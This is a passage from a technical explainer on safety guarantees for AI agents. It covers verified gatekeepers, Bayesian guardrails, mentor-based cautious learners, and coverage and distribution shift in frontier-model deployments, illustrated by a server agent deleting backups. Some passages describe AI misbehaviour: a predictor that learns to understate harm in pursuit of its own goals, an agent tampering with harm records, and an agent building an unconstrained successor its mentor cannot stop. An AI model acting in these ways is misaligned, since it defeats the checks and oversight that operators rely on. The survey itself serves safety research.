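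A monitor can catch the damaged copies in time only if the company has a way to see the damage and undo the deletion. Suppose the company restores every backup copy once a week to check that the files still open, and keeps deleted snapshots in separate storage for thirty days. An engineer would then find the damage while the good snapshot was still recoverable. In general, a monitor protects against an unmodelled danger only if it detects the problem before the harm becomes permanent, and here the company can delay that point without knowing what the danger will be.

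### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024. Its original aims were to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees and to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

Both plans have changed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explained that general AI systems were advancing so fast that building better tools for them made more sense than funding specialised systems. In May 2026, the programme's director, Ammann, set out the new version in *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. Ammann also thinks a timely international consensus on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so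 the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Its first application is cybersecurity, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement, so they are not evidence that world models fail. But they mean the programme will first test the approach where models are easiest to write, which leaves the harder cases open. Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and he wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions. Dickson had made a similar point as an objection, arguing that AI would help with proofs but that many of the greatest difficulties lie in modelling and specification.

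Software is probably where we can come closest to a complete world model. A program follows rules that people wrote, and a proof can cover every possible input, including untested ones. The defence of the proposal likewise recommends it for areas with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do.

As practical evidence, Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that used formally verified components such as seL4, the small core of an operating system. These components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The main obstacle was the effort of proving such systems correct, which grew steeply with their size.

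The list of assumptions can still be incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover. One response is to model the hardware as well, and ARIA's list of possible applications includes processors and firmware. Attackers also make gaps in the model more dangerous. Without an attacker, a system reaches an unmodelled state only by chance. An attacker looks for such a state and returns to it as often as possible, so a situation that is almost absent from past data can become common in deployment.

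For the server company, the assumption comes closest to holding for the gatekeeper's own code. A proof can show that the code never approves a deletion without two successful checks, whatever the agent proposes. Whether the copies contain what customers need depends on disks, cloud accounts and people's earlier mistakes, which are harder to list.

### A different limit: undecidability

Two papers from November 2026 prove that no verifier can handle every program, even with a perfect world model. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper with access to the rules, a program's code and unlimited time. It can eventually confirm every violation of a prohibition by running the program, but no set of checkable rules can approve all safe programs and no unsafe ones. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot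 Be Verified*, extend such results to AI agents that run code. Limiting memory and running time makes the question decidable, but in the worst case it is still too hard to answer in practice. Pérez-Acle calls the obstacle "computational, not informational", which distinguishes it from missing data. A gatekeeper can avoid the computational limit by rejecting whatever it cannot prove safe. The Linux kernel treats small add-on programs this way and therefore rejects some harmless ones, just as the rule about two copies rejects some harmless deletions. Rejecting unproved deletions does not help with the damaged backups, because the gatekeeper has a valid proof for that deletion and approves it. Franco and Gershenson similarly argue that guaranteed-safe AI can ensure safety only if its designers can specify the danger.

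## Acting cautiously on dangers that were never observed

An agent can learn from experience about dangers that nobody can specify in advance, as long as it can recover from its mistakes. It can't learn to avoid permanent mistakes this way, because it finds out that an action is fatal only by taking it.

### Why trial and error fails

Suppose action a always gives a reward of 0.5. In one world, action b always gives 1. In another, once the agent tries b, it gets 0 from then on, whatever it does. Until the agent tries b, it observes the same things in both worlds, so it has to behave the same way in both.

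Until the agent first uses b, it loses 0.5 per step in the good world, where it could have earned 1. From then on, it loses 0.5 per step in the bad world, where it could have kept earning 0.5. At each step, then, it loses at least 0.5 in one world or the other, so its average loss is at least 0.25 per step in one of them, whatever it does and however long it runs.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of choice the "Heaven or Hell" problem. It finds that earlier work avoids the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, giving the agent prior knowledge, or letting it ask for help. The definition of success can hide the assumption that errors are recoverable. Some guarantees compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state onwards, so an agent already in Hell counts as optimal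 because nothing it does there makes any difference.

A trap is a state that permanently lowers what the agent can achieve. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms with such guarantees for broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. The server agent enters a trap if it deletes the only copies of a customer's data. It can't safely learn to avoid this by trial and error, so it has to rely on prior knowledge or help.

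### Trusting the most alarming credible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use prior knowledge to put a limit on the probability of harm. They consider a set of theories about the world that includes the correct one, without knowing which it is. The average of the theories' risk estimates may be too low, but the highest estimate cannot be lower than the correct theory's. The difficulty is deciding which theories to include.

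A theory here is a complete probabilistic account of what the agent will observe. Each theory starts with a prior weight, and Bayes' rule updates the weights after every observation. Let w be the current weight of the true theory.

1. An observation z multiplies w by p(z)/m(z), where p(z) is the probability of z under the true theory and m(z) is its weighted average probability under all theories.
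2. The same observation multiplies 1/w by m(z)/p(z). Since z occurs with probability p(z), the average of this factor is the sum of p(z) × m(z)/p(z), which is at most the sum of m(z), or 1. So 1/w does not grow on average.
3. Ville's inequality, which also limits the betting accounts in the section on test runs, then implies that 1/w has at most a probability of δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value.

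**With probability at least 1−δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight.** This holds even if the observations are not independent, so it also applies to an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns.

To form the committee, rank the theories by weight and keep each one that has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. That combined weight is never more than 1. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, the true theory therefore stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1−δ. In that case, for every action at every step,

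true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory in the set

A guardrail can use this bound to reject any action whose right-hand side exceeds a chosen limit.

Suppose the true theory has a prior weight of 10⁻⁶ and δ is 0.01. Its weight may fall to 10⁻⁸, so α has to be just below 10⁻⁸. The set could then contain a hundred million theories, and a single one that predicts disaster is enough to block an action. The company doesn't know which theory is true, so it doesn't know that theory's prior weight and has to choose α by judgement. If it chooses 10⁻⁸, the guarantee holds only if the true theory started with a weight above 10⁻⁶.

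### Theories that the data cannot separate

A theory that predicts the data badly quickly loses almost all its weight. Suppose a theory starts with the same weight as the leading theory but gives every log entry half the probability that the leading theory does. After 27 entries, its weight is less than 10⁻⁸ of the leading theory's.

But no log can distinguish between the two companies described in the first section. Only one of them has an off-site copy, which makes deletions during a backup failure harmless. Each log entry is equally likely under the theories describing the two companies, so the odds between the theories never change. If the odds start at 10,000 to 1 in favour of an off-site copy, they are still 10,000 to 1 after a million entries.

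The deletion has about a 0.01% chance of destroying data, averaged over the two theories, so a guardrail that applied a 1% limit to this average would allow it. The cautious rule blocks it because a relative weight of 10⁻⁴ is far above 10⁻⁸. Blocking it is safe at both companies.

The drawback is that, at the company with the off-site copy, the rule keeps blocking harmless deletions until there is evidence from outside the log, such as an engineer finding the copy. That finding would remove the alarming theory from the set only if it were at least 10,000 times as probable under the theory with the copy as under the one without it.

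Bengio and colleagues also prove that, for independent draws from one distribution, the weight of the true theory approaches 1 if no two theories predict the same distribution of observations. After enough data, a guardrail can then use a single theory, the one with the highest product of weight and predicted harm, and this theory's estimate will be at least the true risk. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed. It also requires the data to cover something on which the theories' predictions differ, and the data doesn't do this for the two theories about the off-site copy.

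Both results need the true theory to have a positive prior weight. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise with an example like this one. A coin is fair, but the only theories allowed are that it lands heads 60% or 40% of the time. The weights then swing back and forth forever, and each theory repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to certainty. On the servers, the true theory might be that a software fault damaged the data before anyone copied them. If no theory includes this possibility, the bound does not apply. If a theory includes it but has a prior weight of 10⁻¹², an α of 10⁻⁸ may exclude that theory.

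The same difficulty affects the definition of harm. One theory may predict when harm occurs, while another predicts when somebody records it. As long as the recording works, the data don't change the theories' relative odds. Because the agent sees only the record, a recording failure shifts the odds towards the second theory, which is wrong. With a small enough α, both theories very probably stay in the set until the first such failure, so the guardrail can block a first attempt to tamper with the record, provided that tampering is harm under the correct theory.

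### What caution costs in an experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten visible yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. A pull pays one unit for each paying feature the arm has, plus random noise. If the payment exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is about what the best arm pays on average, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. The 1,024 possible hidden lists have equal prior weight. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps.

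With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At these lax settings, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a true explosion risk of 50%. Over all actions, however, it overestimated the risk considerably more often than the theorem requires, because it did so for the less dangerous ones. A company that checked only how often its guardrail overestimated the risk could therefore miss that it underestimates the risk of the most dangerous actions.

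The theorem guarantees that the estimate is high enough with probability at least 1 − 1,024α. This bound is negative for any α above about 0.001, so it provides no guarantee at the lax settings. Reaching 99% confidence requires an α of about 10⁻⁵ or less, where the guardrail is extremely conservative.

This was also an easy case, because the true theory was always on the list and each pull gave information about the other arms, and neither is true of real servers. The limit on risk per action also matters. Even a guardrail given the true theory had many explosions when it allowed a 10% risk at each step, because 25 steps at that risk give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

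Bengio and colleagues list over-caution among the open problems. Some simple theories will always fit the data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

### Agents that leave new events to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already designed such an agent. It collects the most probable world models until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. Pessimism alone would keep the agent from ever exploring, so it sometimes lets a mentor choose the action. It does this when the mentor could do much better under a randomly drawn model, and whenever its own worst-case value is zero. Offline learning applies a similar pessimism to actions with little data.

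The safety proof relies on theories that the data cannot separate. Take any event E that has never happened, such as "delete snapshots while the backup system is down". The set of world models includes a copy of the true model that agrees with it until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before E can count against this copy, so its weight remains a fixed multiple c of the true model's weight. If β is close enough to 1, the copy always stays in the set. An action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another action or hands over to the mentor. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

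(1−β) / (c × prior weight of the true model)

With a prior weight of 10⁻⁶ and c = 10⁻³, keeping this below 1% requires β to be within 10⁻¹¹ of 1.

Nobody has to define E or label it as bad. The theorem assumes that the model class contains the true environment and the altered copies, that real rewards stay above some positive minimum, and that one can compute from the agent's record of observations and actions whether E has happened. Over time, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and asks less and less often, but the theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes.

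Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain a rate with a simpler design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. A separate rule gives control to a mentor whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. If the agent believes with probability q that a reward of −L is about to start and never stop, its predicted value is at most

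1 − (L+1) × q

With L = 1,000, a q of 0.2% is enough to call the mentor.

The prior covers every computable environment, and each additional bit of program length halves an environment's weight. If a K-bit program can recognise an event, then setting L ≥ 2^(K+C), where C is a constant the theorem does not specify, ensures that the agent's own policy never causes the event before a mentor has. The protection weakens each time the event recurs.

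In return, the agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, on all but roughly T^(2/3) of its first T steps. But the error bound grows with L², so it guarantees nothing until T exceeds about L⁶. For L = 1,000, that is 10¹⁸ steps, and if C is zero, this L covers only events that a program of about ten bits can recognise. The level of caution that the theorems require for protection against complicated events is therefore far higher than the level at which they guarantee learning in a reasonable time. Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments will have to show whether a workable balance exists.

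They also note that no computer can run the agent exactly as defined, and that it avoids good new events as much as bad ones. The agent may never achieve a result that none of the mentors could. It might also build a successor without the same constraints, which the mentor may be unable to stop.

### Agents that learn which actions are safe

Kosoy's agent treats the mentor's habits as evidence of safety. It starts with N hypotheses, each describing the environment and how the mentor behaves in it. The agent takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis it still considers possible, the mentor might take that action in the same state. Otherwise it delegates to the mentor. Since the mentor never enters a trap, any action the mentor might take is safe. During a backup failure, the server agent would delegate rather than delete snapshots itself if, under even one remaining hypothesis,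 the operators never delete snapshots in that situation.

This agent can outperform its mentor and approach the best possible result. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on its average loss falls by a factor of ten, while the number of delegations grows about tenfold. The proof requires a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses, and one of the hypotheses must be true. The guarantee is also impractical for long lists of hypotheses. With N hypotheses, the bound is informative only for horizons longer than about N⁶ steps, even without the other factors in the formula, so a thousand hypotheses already require 10¹⁸ steps.

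Real agents hardly ever see exactly the same state twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore allow infinitely many states and assume that the mentor's advice carries over to similar ones. If the mentor recommends an action in one state, following the advice in another adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two. (L is a constant here, unrelated to the reward of −L.)

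This assumption alone is not enough. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of situation, each with its own safe action, and the agent makes a million decisions but may ask the mentor only 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 kinds of situation, and about half of its guesses are wrong. In Plaut and colleagues' construction, with L = 1 and states described by a number between 0 and 1, each wrong guess has an average risk of only 0.0025%. But after about 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent has roughly one chance in 80,000 of having avoided catastrophe, whereas the mentor would certainly avoid it. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any agent whose rate of questions falls to zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of decisions grows.

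The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent imitates the mentor, but before taking an action it asks for help unless the mentor has already recommended that action in a state close enough to the current one. Over the whole run, both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of decisions on which it asks for help then fall towards zero.

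Here too, the data have to cover the dangerous cases. In one version of the theorem, no set of states may occur more than 1/σ times as often as under a fixed reference distribution. This limits a density ratio, as the concentrability coefficient does in offline learning. The other version allows any sequence of states but needs a more restricted class of policies.

Progress is also slow. If ten numbers describe a state, halving the extra risk takes about two million times as many decisions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives about 720,000 questions in a run of a million decisions.

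In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the method to agents that must also earn rewards and whose actions determine which states come next. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, even when the agent is never reset and some actions are irreversible.

### What the mentor must already know

These guarantees make different demands on the mentor:

| Agent | What the mentor must do | What the agent achieves |
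|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent | Never cause the harmful event | At least the mentor's reward, eventually |
| Golden Handcuffs | Never cause the harmful event (applies to every mentor) | About the best mentor's reward or more, at most steps |
| Delegative learning | Never enter a trap in any state, and choose the best action with at least a small fixed probability | Close to the best possible reward |
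| Asking for help | Follow a fixed policy from a known class, and be almost always safe | Nearly the mentor's safety, and in the later version nearly the mentor's reward |

The mentor only needs to know one safe action for the current state, and doesn't have to recognise every dangerous action or explain why it is dangerous. The guarantees also depend on what the mentor would do in states that nobody has logged. The server operators never deleted snapshots during a logged backup failure, which suggests they are suitable mentors, but doesn't show how they would act in unlogged states. For example, if a power cut restarts the servers with half of the disks missing, the agent hands over to an engineer who may never have seen this situation either.

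The mentor's knowledge takes the place of the missing data. The company can test some of that knowledge without risk by staging power cuts on a test server and watching what its engineers do.

A mentor is less useful if they lack the same information as the agent. If the monitoring service reports a failed backup system as healthy, an engineer looking at the same screen would also delete the old snapshots. The guarantee for agents that ask for help still holds, because the agent is as safe as its mentor, but the customer still loses the data. The pessimistic agent would not ask, because nothing in its record looks new. The mentor would need information the agent lacks, such as what they would learn by opening the backup copies.

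The theorems also assume that the mentor can act within a single step, but an engineer on call at night may need ten minutes. A mentor who takes over must also deal with the consequences of what the agent has already done. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers still need to study how feasible it is for mentors to remain safe under these conditions.

### The Scientist AI predictor

The Bayesian guardrail and the mentor-based agents of Cohen, Hutter and Ebtekar all need calculations too large for realistic problems. In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and it can make errors that exact Bayesian reasoning would not. It might even have learned to give low estimates of harm because they lead to some outcome it pursues.

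LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is working on this problem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed network called the Scientist AI Predictor. It answers questions with probabilities, and two features of its training are meant to keep it from learning goals of its own.

The training data separate facts from claims. If a server manual mentions an off-site copy, the data record that the manual's author wrote this, and the predictor has to estimate whether the copy exists. The predictor can therefore use manuals and accident reports that are not in the operators' log without assuming that what they say is true.

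Training also never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. Developers must not select a version because its predictions led to good results in use. They can add those results to the data for a later training run, but only as further observations to explain.

The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause a specified harm too often even behind a guardrail:

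probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ R × C

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and the theorem does not give real values for R or C. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates, or very large ones. They argue that C is small because nothing in training rewards those underestimates.

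This argument covers hidden goals, which the earlier Bayesian bounds do not, but it doesn't extend to accidents like the server deletion, which a single honest mistake can cause. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing power. They also measure safety relative to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the data, and call it "a separate, credible question" whether the data reveal the relevant hazards. Their argument that predictions become accurate as data accumulate assumes that the candidates include a correct causal model, and that the data eventually reveal as much about the world's causal structure as all observable facts together would. The operators' log does not meet the second condition, however long it grows.

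The predictor leaves several decisions to the system that uses it. The system's guardrail compares the odds of harm from an action with the odds of harm from abstaining, and blocks the action if the ratio is too high. Suppose the predictor puts the risk of data loss at one in 10,000 for the deletion and one in a million for doing nothing. The deletion raises the odds a hundredfold, so a guardrail with a tenfold limit would block it and one with a thousandfold limit would allow it.

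The estimate of one in 10,000 is also an average over theories. An honest predictor would give it at both companies, even though the deletion is certain to destroy data at one of them. To be safe, that company has to set a strict limit or add a rule based on the most alarming credible theory. It also has to decide what happens after a refusal, since the disk will still be full.

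## Checking the assumptions against a frontier-model deployment

Suppose the server company replaces its agent with a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose language models, and a reviewer has to judge the guarantee that comes with it. The bounds in earlier sections depend on six assumptions that the reviewer can check: a finite density ratio, a small uncovered share, stable inputs, independent cases, recognisable harm and an unchanged model. Research on how developers train these models also uses the term "coverage", but with a different meaning.

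### Coverage of good responses

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. In post-training, they adapt it to particular tasks, often by reinforcement learning. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study when pretraining produces a model that post-training can improve. They measure this with the coverage profile:

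Cov_N = probability that π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N

Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the training data, π is the probability of that response in the data, and π̂ is its probability under the model. Cov_N is an uncovered share like u, with C = N, but it counts responses that the model rarely produces.

N is also the number of attempts in best-of-N sampling, where the model writes N responses and a scoring rule keeps the best. If a good response is at most N times rarer under the model than under a good policy, N attempts will probably find it. Chen and colleagues prove that the reward this method loses is roughly Cov_N, calculated for the good policy, so good coverage is necessary and sufficient for the method to work.

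Developers usually track how well the model predicts text, and the KL divergence measures how far it falls short of perfect prediction. A low KL implies good coverage, since Cov_N ≤ KL/ln(N/e). But KL for a whole response generally grows with its length. If it is 10, this inequality guarantees a Cov_N of 0.1 only for N of about 10⁴⁴. The main theorem gives a much better bound for a model trained on n examples:

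Cov_N ≲ (1/ln N) × (fine complexity)/n + (coarse complexity + ln(1/δ))/n

The two complexities are logarithms of the number of models needed to approximate every candidate model, closely for one and roughly for the other. Response length does not appear explicitly. The theorem assumes that one of the candidates matches the data distribution exactly.

In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, KL at the end of training grew in proportion to response length, while coverage did not depend on length. KL improved steadily during training even when coverage got worse. For large N, coverage predicted whether N attempts would include a correct answer better than KL did.

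The last term of the theorem allows for responses missing from the data. A response that never appears in a million examples probably has a frequency below about 3 per million, so a model that never produces it loses little coverage. A developer who wants good answers can accept that loss, but a safety reviewer can't if those three cases in a million are the ones that destroy data.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines how reinforcement learning affects coverage. It defines response coverage as the average over prompts of 1/(probability of an optimal response), which is the expected number of attempts until the model gives one. REINFORCE, the basis of the widely used algorithms PPO and GRPO, can greatly increase this number while the average reward rises. In a problem constructed in the paper, the pretrained model needs at most six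 attempts on average, but during training the number grows exponentially in 1/√ε, where ε is the permitted loss in reward. The model then almost never produces an optimal response, so it has hardly anything to learn from. This happens even with exact gradients and a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model.

Their remedy is to measure that penalty from the most recent version of the model, resetting the reference after each round of training. If every round reached its target exactly, the model after t rounds would satisfy

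π_t(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) × e^(tη × reward)

where η sets how far each round may move. If each round comes close enough to its target, the loss in reward after T rounds is at most ln(2C_base)/(ηT), where C_base is the pretrained model's response coverage. For most prompts, an optimal response also stays at least half as likely as it was under the pretrained model. With C_base = 6, η = 1 and T = 100, the loss is at most 0.025 and "most prompts" means at least 79%. In a simulation with exact gradients, coverage kept improving with resets, while REINFORCE got stuck for a long time. The complete guarantees for particular algorithms mostly concern simplified models that give one response per prompt, and Huang and colleagues leave agents that act over many steps to future work.

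### Why safety needs a different kind of coverage

Both papers are about whether a model can find good responses to a given distribution of prompts. A safety guarantee also depends on whether those prompts include the dangerous situations. The server agent could have excellent response coverage in training even if none of its training prompts were about a failed backup. If some were, they could all be among the 21% for which the theorem gives no guarantee.

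Suppose a harmful response and a safe one start out equally likely, and the safe one earns a reward of 1 and the harmful one 0. Under the formula for π_t with η = 1, the odds of the harmful response fall to about 45 in a million after ten rounds of training and below one in a billion after 21. But if backups worked in every training environment, deleting snapshots earned the same reward as any other way of freeing space, so its odds stayed the same however long training lasted.

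Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call training support-preserving if every response that the pretrained model could give remains possible afterwards. They prove that if the pretrained model could answer a prompt harmfully, so can the trained one, even with the right reward. Such training multiplies the probability of each harmful response by a positive factor, so the total stays positive. This rules out a guarantee that harm is impossible, but not a guarantee that it is rarer than a stated rate, because the remaining probability can be arbitrarily small.

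Dutt and colleagues also tested filters that sample several responses and return the one that looks least risky. With a simple filter and a 120-billion-parameter model, 24% of responses to adversarial prompts were harmful with one sample, 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. They describe this as a plateau above zero, although the rate was still falling at the largest number of samples. A keyword rule decided what counted as harmful. The filters also had to return one of the model's responses, whereas the gatekeeper in the section on world models can refuse every deletion.

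### Density ratios over whole responses

The density ratio of a response is the product of the ratios of its tokens. Suppose an updated model gives every token of a 1,000-token response 1.05 times the probability the old model gave it. The ratio for the whole response is then 1.05¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²¹. If the factor were 1.001, the ratio would be only about 2.7. In offline reinforcement learning, this exponential growth with length is called the curse of horizon, and the steps are decisions rather than tokens. The density ratio is finite in both examples, as the assumption requires, but a bound multiplied by 10²¹ is useless.

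Few responses reach the largest ratio, so we can count the extreme ones in u instead. Suppose the old model chooses each token from two equally likely options, and the new model picks the first option with probability 0.525. About 1.7% of the new model's responses then have a ratio above 100, and about one in a million has a ratio above 6,400. If the old model fails in 2 of every million responses, the inequality from the first section is tightest at a C of about 600, where it limits the new model's failures to about 1,800 per million. This limit is about 900 times the old model's failure rate, even though the prompts are the same and each token's probability changed by 5%.

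Coarser descriptions avoid this problem. For tasks where only the final answer matters, Chen and colleagues suggest comparing only the answers and ignoring the reasoning. The server company could likewise sort responses into "delete snapshots", "extend the disk" and "page an engineer". The ratio for each group is an average of the ratios within it, so it can't exceed the largest of them and is usually far smaller.

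This assumes that a group is equally dangerous under both models. Suppose the new model deletes snapshots as often as the old one but uses clean-up scripts instead of single commands, and the scripts more often contain a faulty file pattern. The ratio for "delete snapshots" is exactly 1, even though the new model destroys more data.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a set of safety-training prompts with three safety benchmarks and shows that comparing them only by harm category can hide large differences between individual prompts. Malware and cyberattacks make up 2.1% of the training prompts and 11.8% of the benchmark prompts, a manageable ratio of 5.6. But a classifier could tell the two sources apart almost perfectly, so the individual prompts hardly overlapped. Harm categories that each make up less than 5% of the training prompts account for 39% of the benchmark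 prompts. The paper's training method reduced harmful responses in these categories from 29.7% to 7.5%, and in the better-covered ones from 16.5% to 4.4%.

### What moves deployment away from the data

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour in real use. Many tests don't measure the ability they are meant to, good scores do not reliably predict real-world behaviour, and nobody can anticipate every way a system might fail. In one cited study, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. The report concludes that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

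One cause of shift is **new users**. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM*, compared groups of English prompts from the WildChat collection on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Random samples scored 0.96, prompts from different periods 0.54, those from different kinds of user 0.61 and those from different regions 0.05. They also trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on one group and tested them on another. A judge compared the quality of their answers with that of models whose training data included the target group. When the groups came from different periods, the models without such data lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. When the groups came from different kinds of user, they lost 87% and won 2%, even though the similarity score was higher. A similarity score can therefore be a poor guide to the consequences of a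 shift. The comparison did not measure safety.

**New tools** change both what a model can do and what it sees. Williams and colleagues tried to reproduce about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using a language model to simulate the tools' responses. Another model was then given a real and a simulated session and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when the simulator had the original session, the matching code, records of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. The method worked on sessions for which OpenAI had the full state of the code, but OpenAI has no comparable records for a tool that nobody has used yet.

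An attacker can raise an input's density ratio very quickly. If ordinary users send the input once in a billion requests, and an attacker sends it 1,000 times in the next million, its density ratio is a million. A bound based on last month's traffic can fail within an hour of an attacker discovering the input.

Updates change the system, so a new version of the model may fail in situations that the old one handled well. The old version may also fail in them if its system prompt changes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an assessment must therefore address the system as configured, under its real operating conditions. If the server agent gains permission to close cloud accounts, its earlier test record does not cover that permission, even though its weights are the same.

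The system can also change the conditions it works in, even without a new user, tool or attacker. If the server agent clears disks so quickly that engineers start letting them run fuller, there will be less time to react when the backup system fails than there was in the log.

These shifts can also change which model is safest. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) compares safety routers, which send each request to one of several models, with the best single model. On a chat benchmark with 44 models, the model that did the least harm in some categories answered harmfully in 11.3% of cases when tested on others, although at least one model did no harm in each held-out set. When the requests were split at random instead, the gap between the chosen model and the best one was only about 3 percentage points. On a benchmark for agents, holding out whole groups of tasks made the gap seven to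 nine times as large as random splits did. Routing helped little because the router usually sent every request to the model that would have been chosen anyway for its low harm on the earlier data. A company that picks its model by past safety scores may pick the wrong one for a new kind of danger.

### Four deployments compared

| Assumption | Fixed classifier, stable traffic | Chat assistant | Tool-using agent | Agent doing novel research |
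|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite density ratio | Met, if tests come from live traffic | Approximated, for topics but not whole responses | Approximated, for a short list of actions | Not met |
| Small uncovered share | Met, if tests keep up with traffic | Approximated with recent conversations | Not met, unless tools and tasks are few | Not met |
| Stable inputs | Met until the traffic changes | Approximated over short periods | Not met, since its actions change what it sees | Not met |
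| Independent cases | Approximated by random sampling | Approximated by counting users, not messages | Approximated by counting whole runs | Not met, since each project builds on the last |
| Recognisable harm | Met, if people can label the cases | Approximated by automated graders | Approximated where someone can check the results | Not met for unfamiliar harms |
| Unchanged model | Met, if the company freezes it | Approximated between updates | Approximated, if tools, memory and permissions are frozen too | Not met, if it builds its own tools |

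Most of the certificates from test runs were designed for cases like a classifier that sorts incoming tickets into "routine" and "urgent", with staff labelling a random sample every week. These certificates hold only if the traffic stays stable. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that classifiers which read a model's internal signals struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations. Shifts toward either are ordinary in a live service.

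OpenAI's release forecasts are the best available evidence about the chat assistant. Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 30 per million or more, and their audit of GPT-5.4 found none. A slightly rarer behaviour could still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion responses. Their data also left out business customers and conversations with attached files. Inputs and settings also changed, and misbehaviour rates typically varied more within one release than between successive releases, possibly because of updates to the system prompt.

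The company can still get a useful bound on routine incidents for the tool-using agent if it lists every action the agent may take and counts whole runs. Novel research is different because its results are valuable only if nobody has produced them before. If an agent designs a new storage system, no deployment data resembles its work, so u may be close to 1.

The independence assumption is a concern in all four deployments, because copies of one model share its faults. Suppose the company has 1,000 customers, each with a copy of the server agent. If the copies fail independently, each with a probability of one in 1,000 per day, an average of one customer a day loses data. If a shared fault with the same daily probability makes all the copies fail at once, the average is the same, but all 1,000 customers lose data on the same day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) warns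 that many applications depend on a few models, and that even separately developed models may share weaknesses.

If checks catch a share r of harmful runs, n runs without detected harm give an upper limit of about 3/(r × n) on the rate of harmful runs, instead of 3/n. For 300,000 runs, that is 10 per million if the checks catch everything and 100 per million if they catch a tenth. If the checks always miss a certain kind of harm, the runs give no limit on its rate.

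### Narrowing the deployment

The company can make these assumptions more realistic by letting the agent do less. It might give the agent only tickets about full disks, allow it three actions and send everything else to an engineer. The reviewer can then list the combinations of state and action and ask for tests of each, including staged backup failures. Much real work may be repetitive enough for an agent this limited. In a small sample that Seegmiller and Preum read by hand, heavy users tended to send prompts based on templates, while occasional users asked about a wider range of topics.

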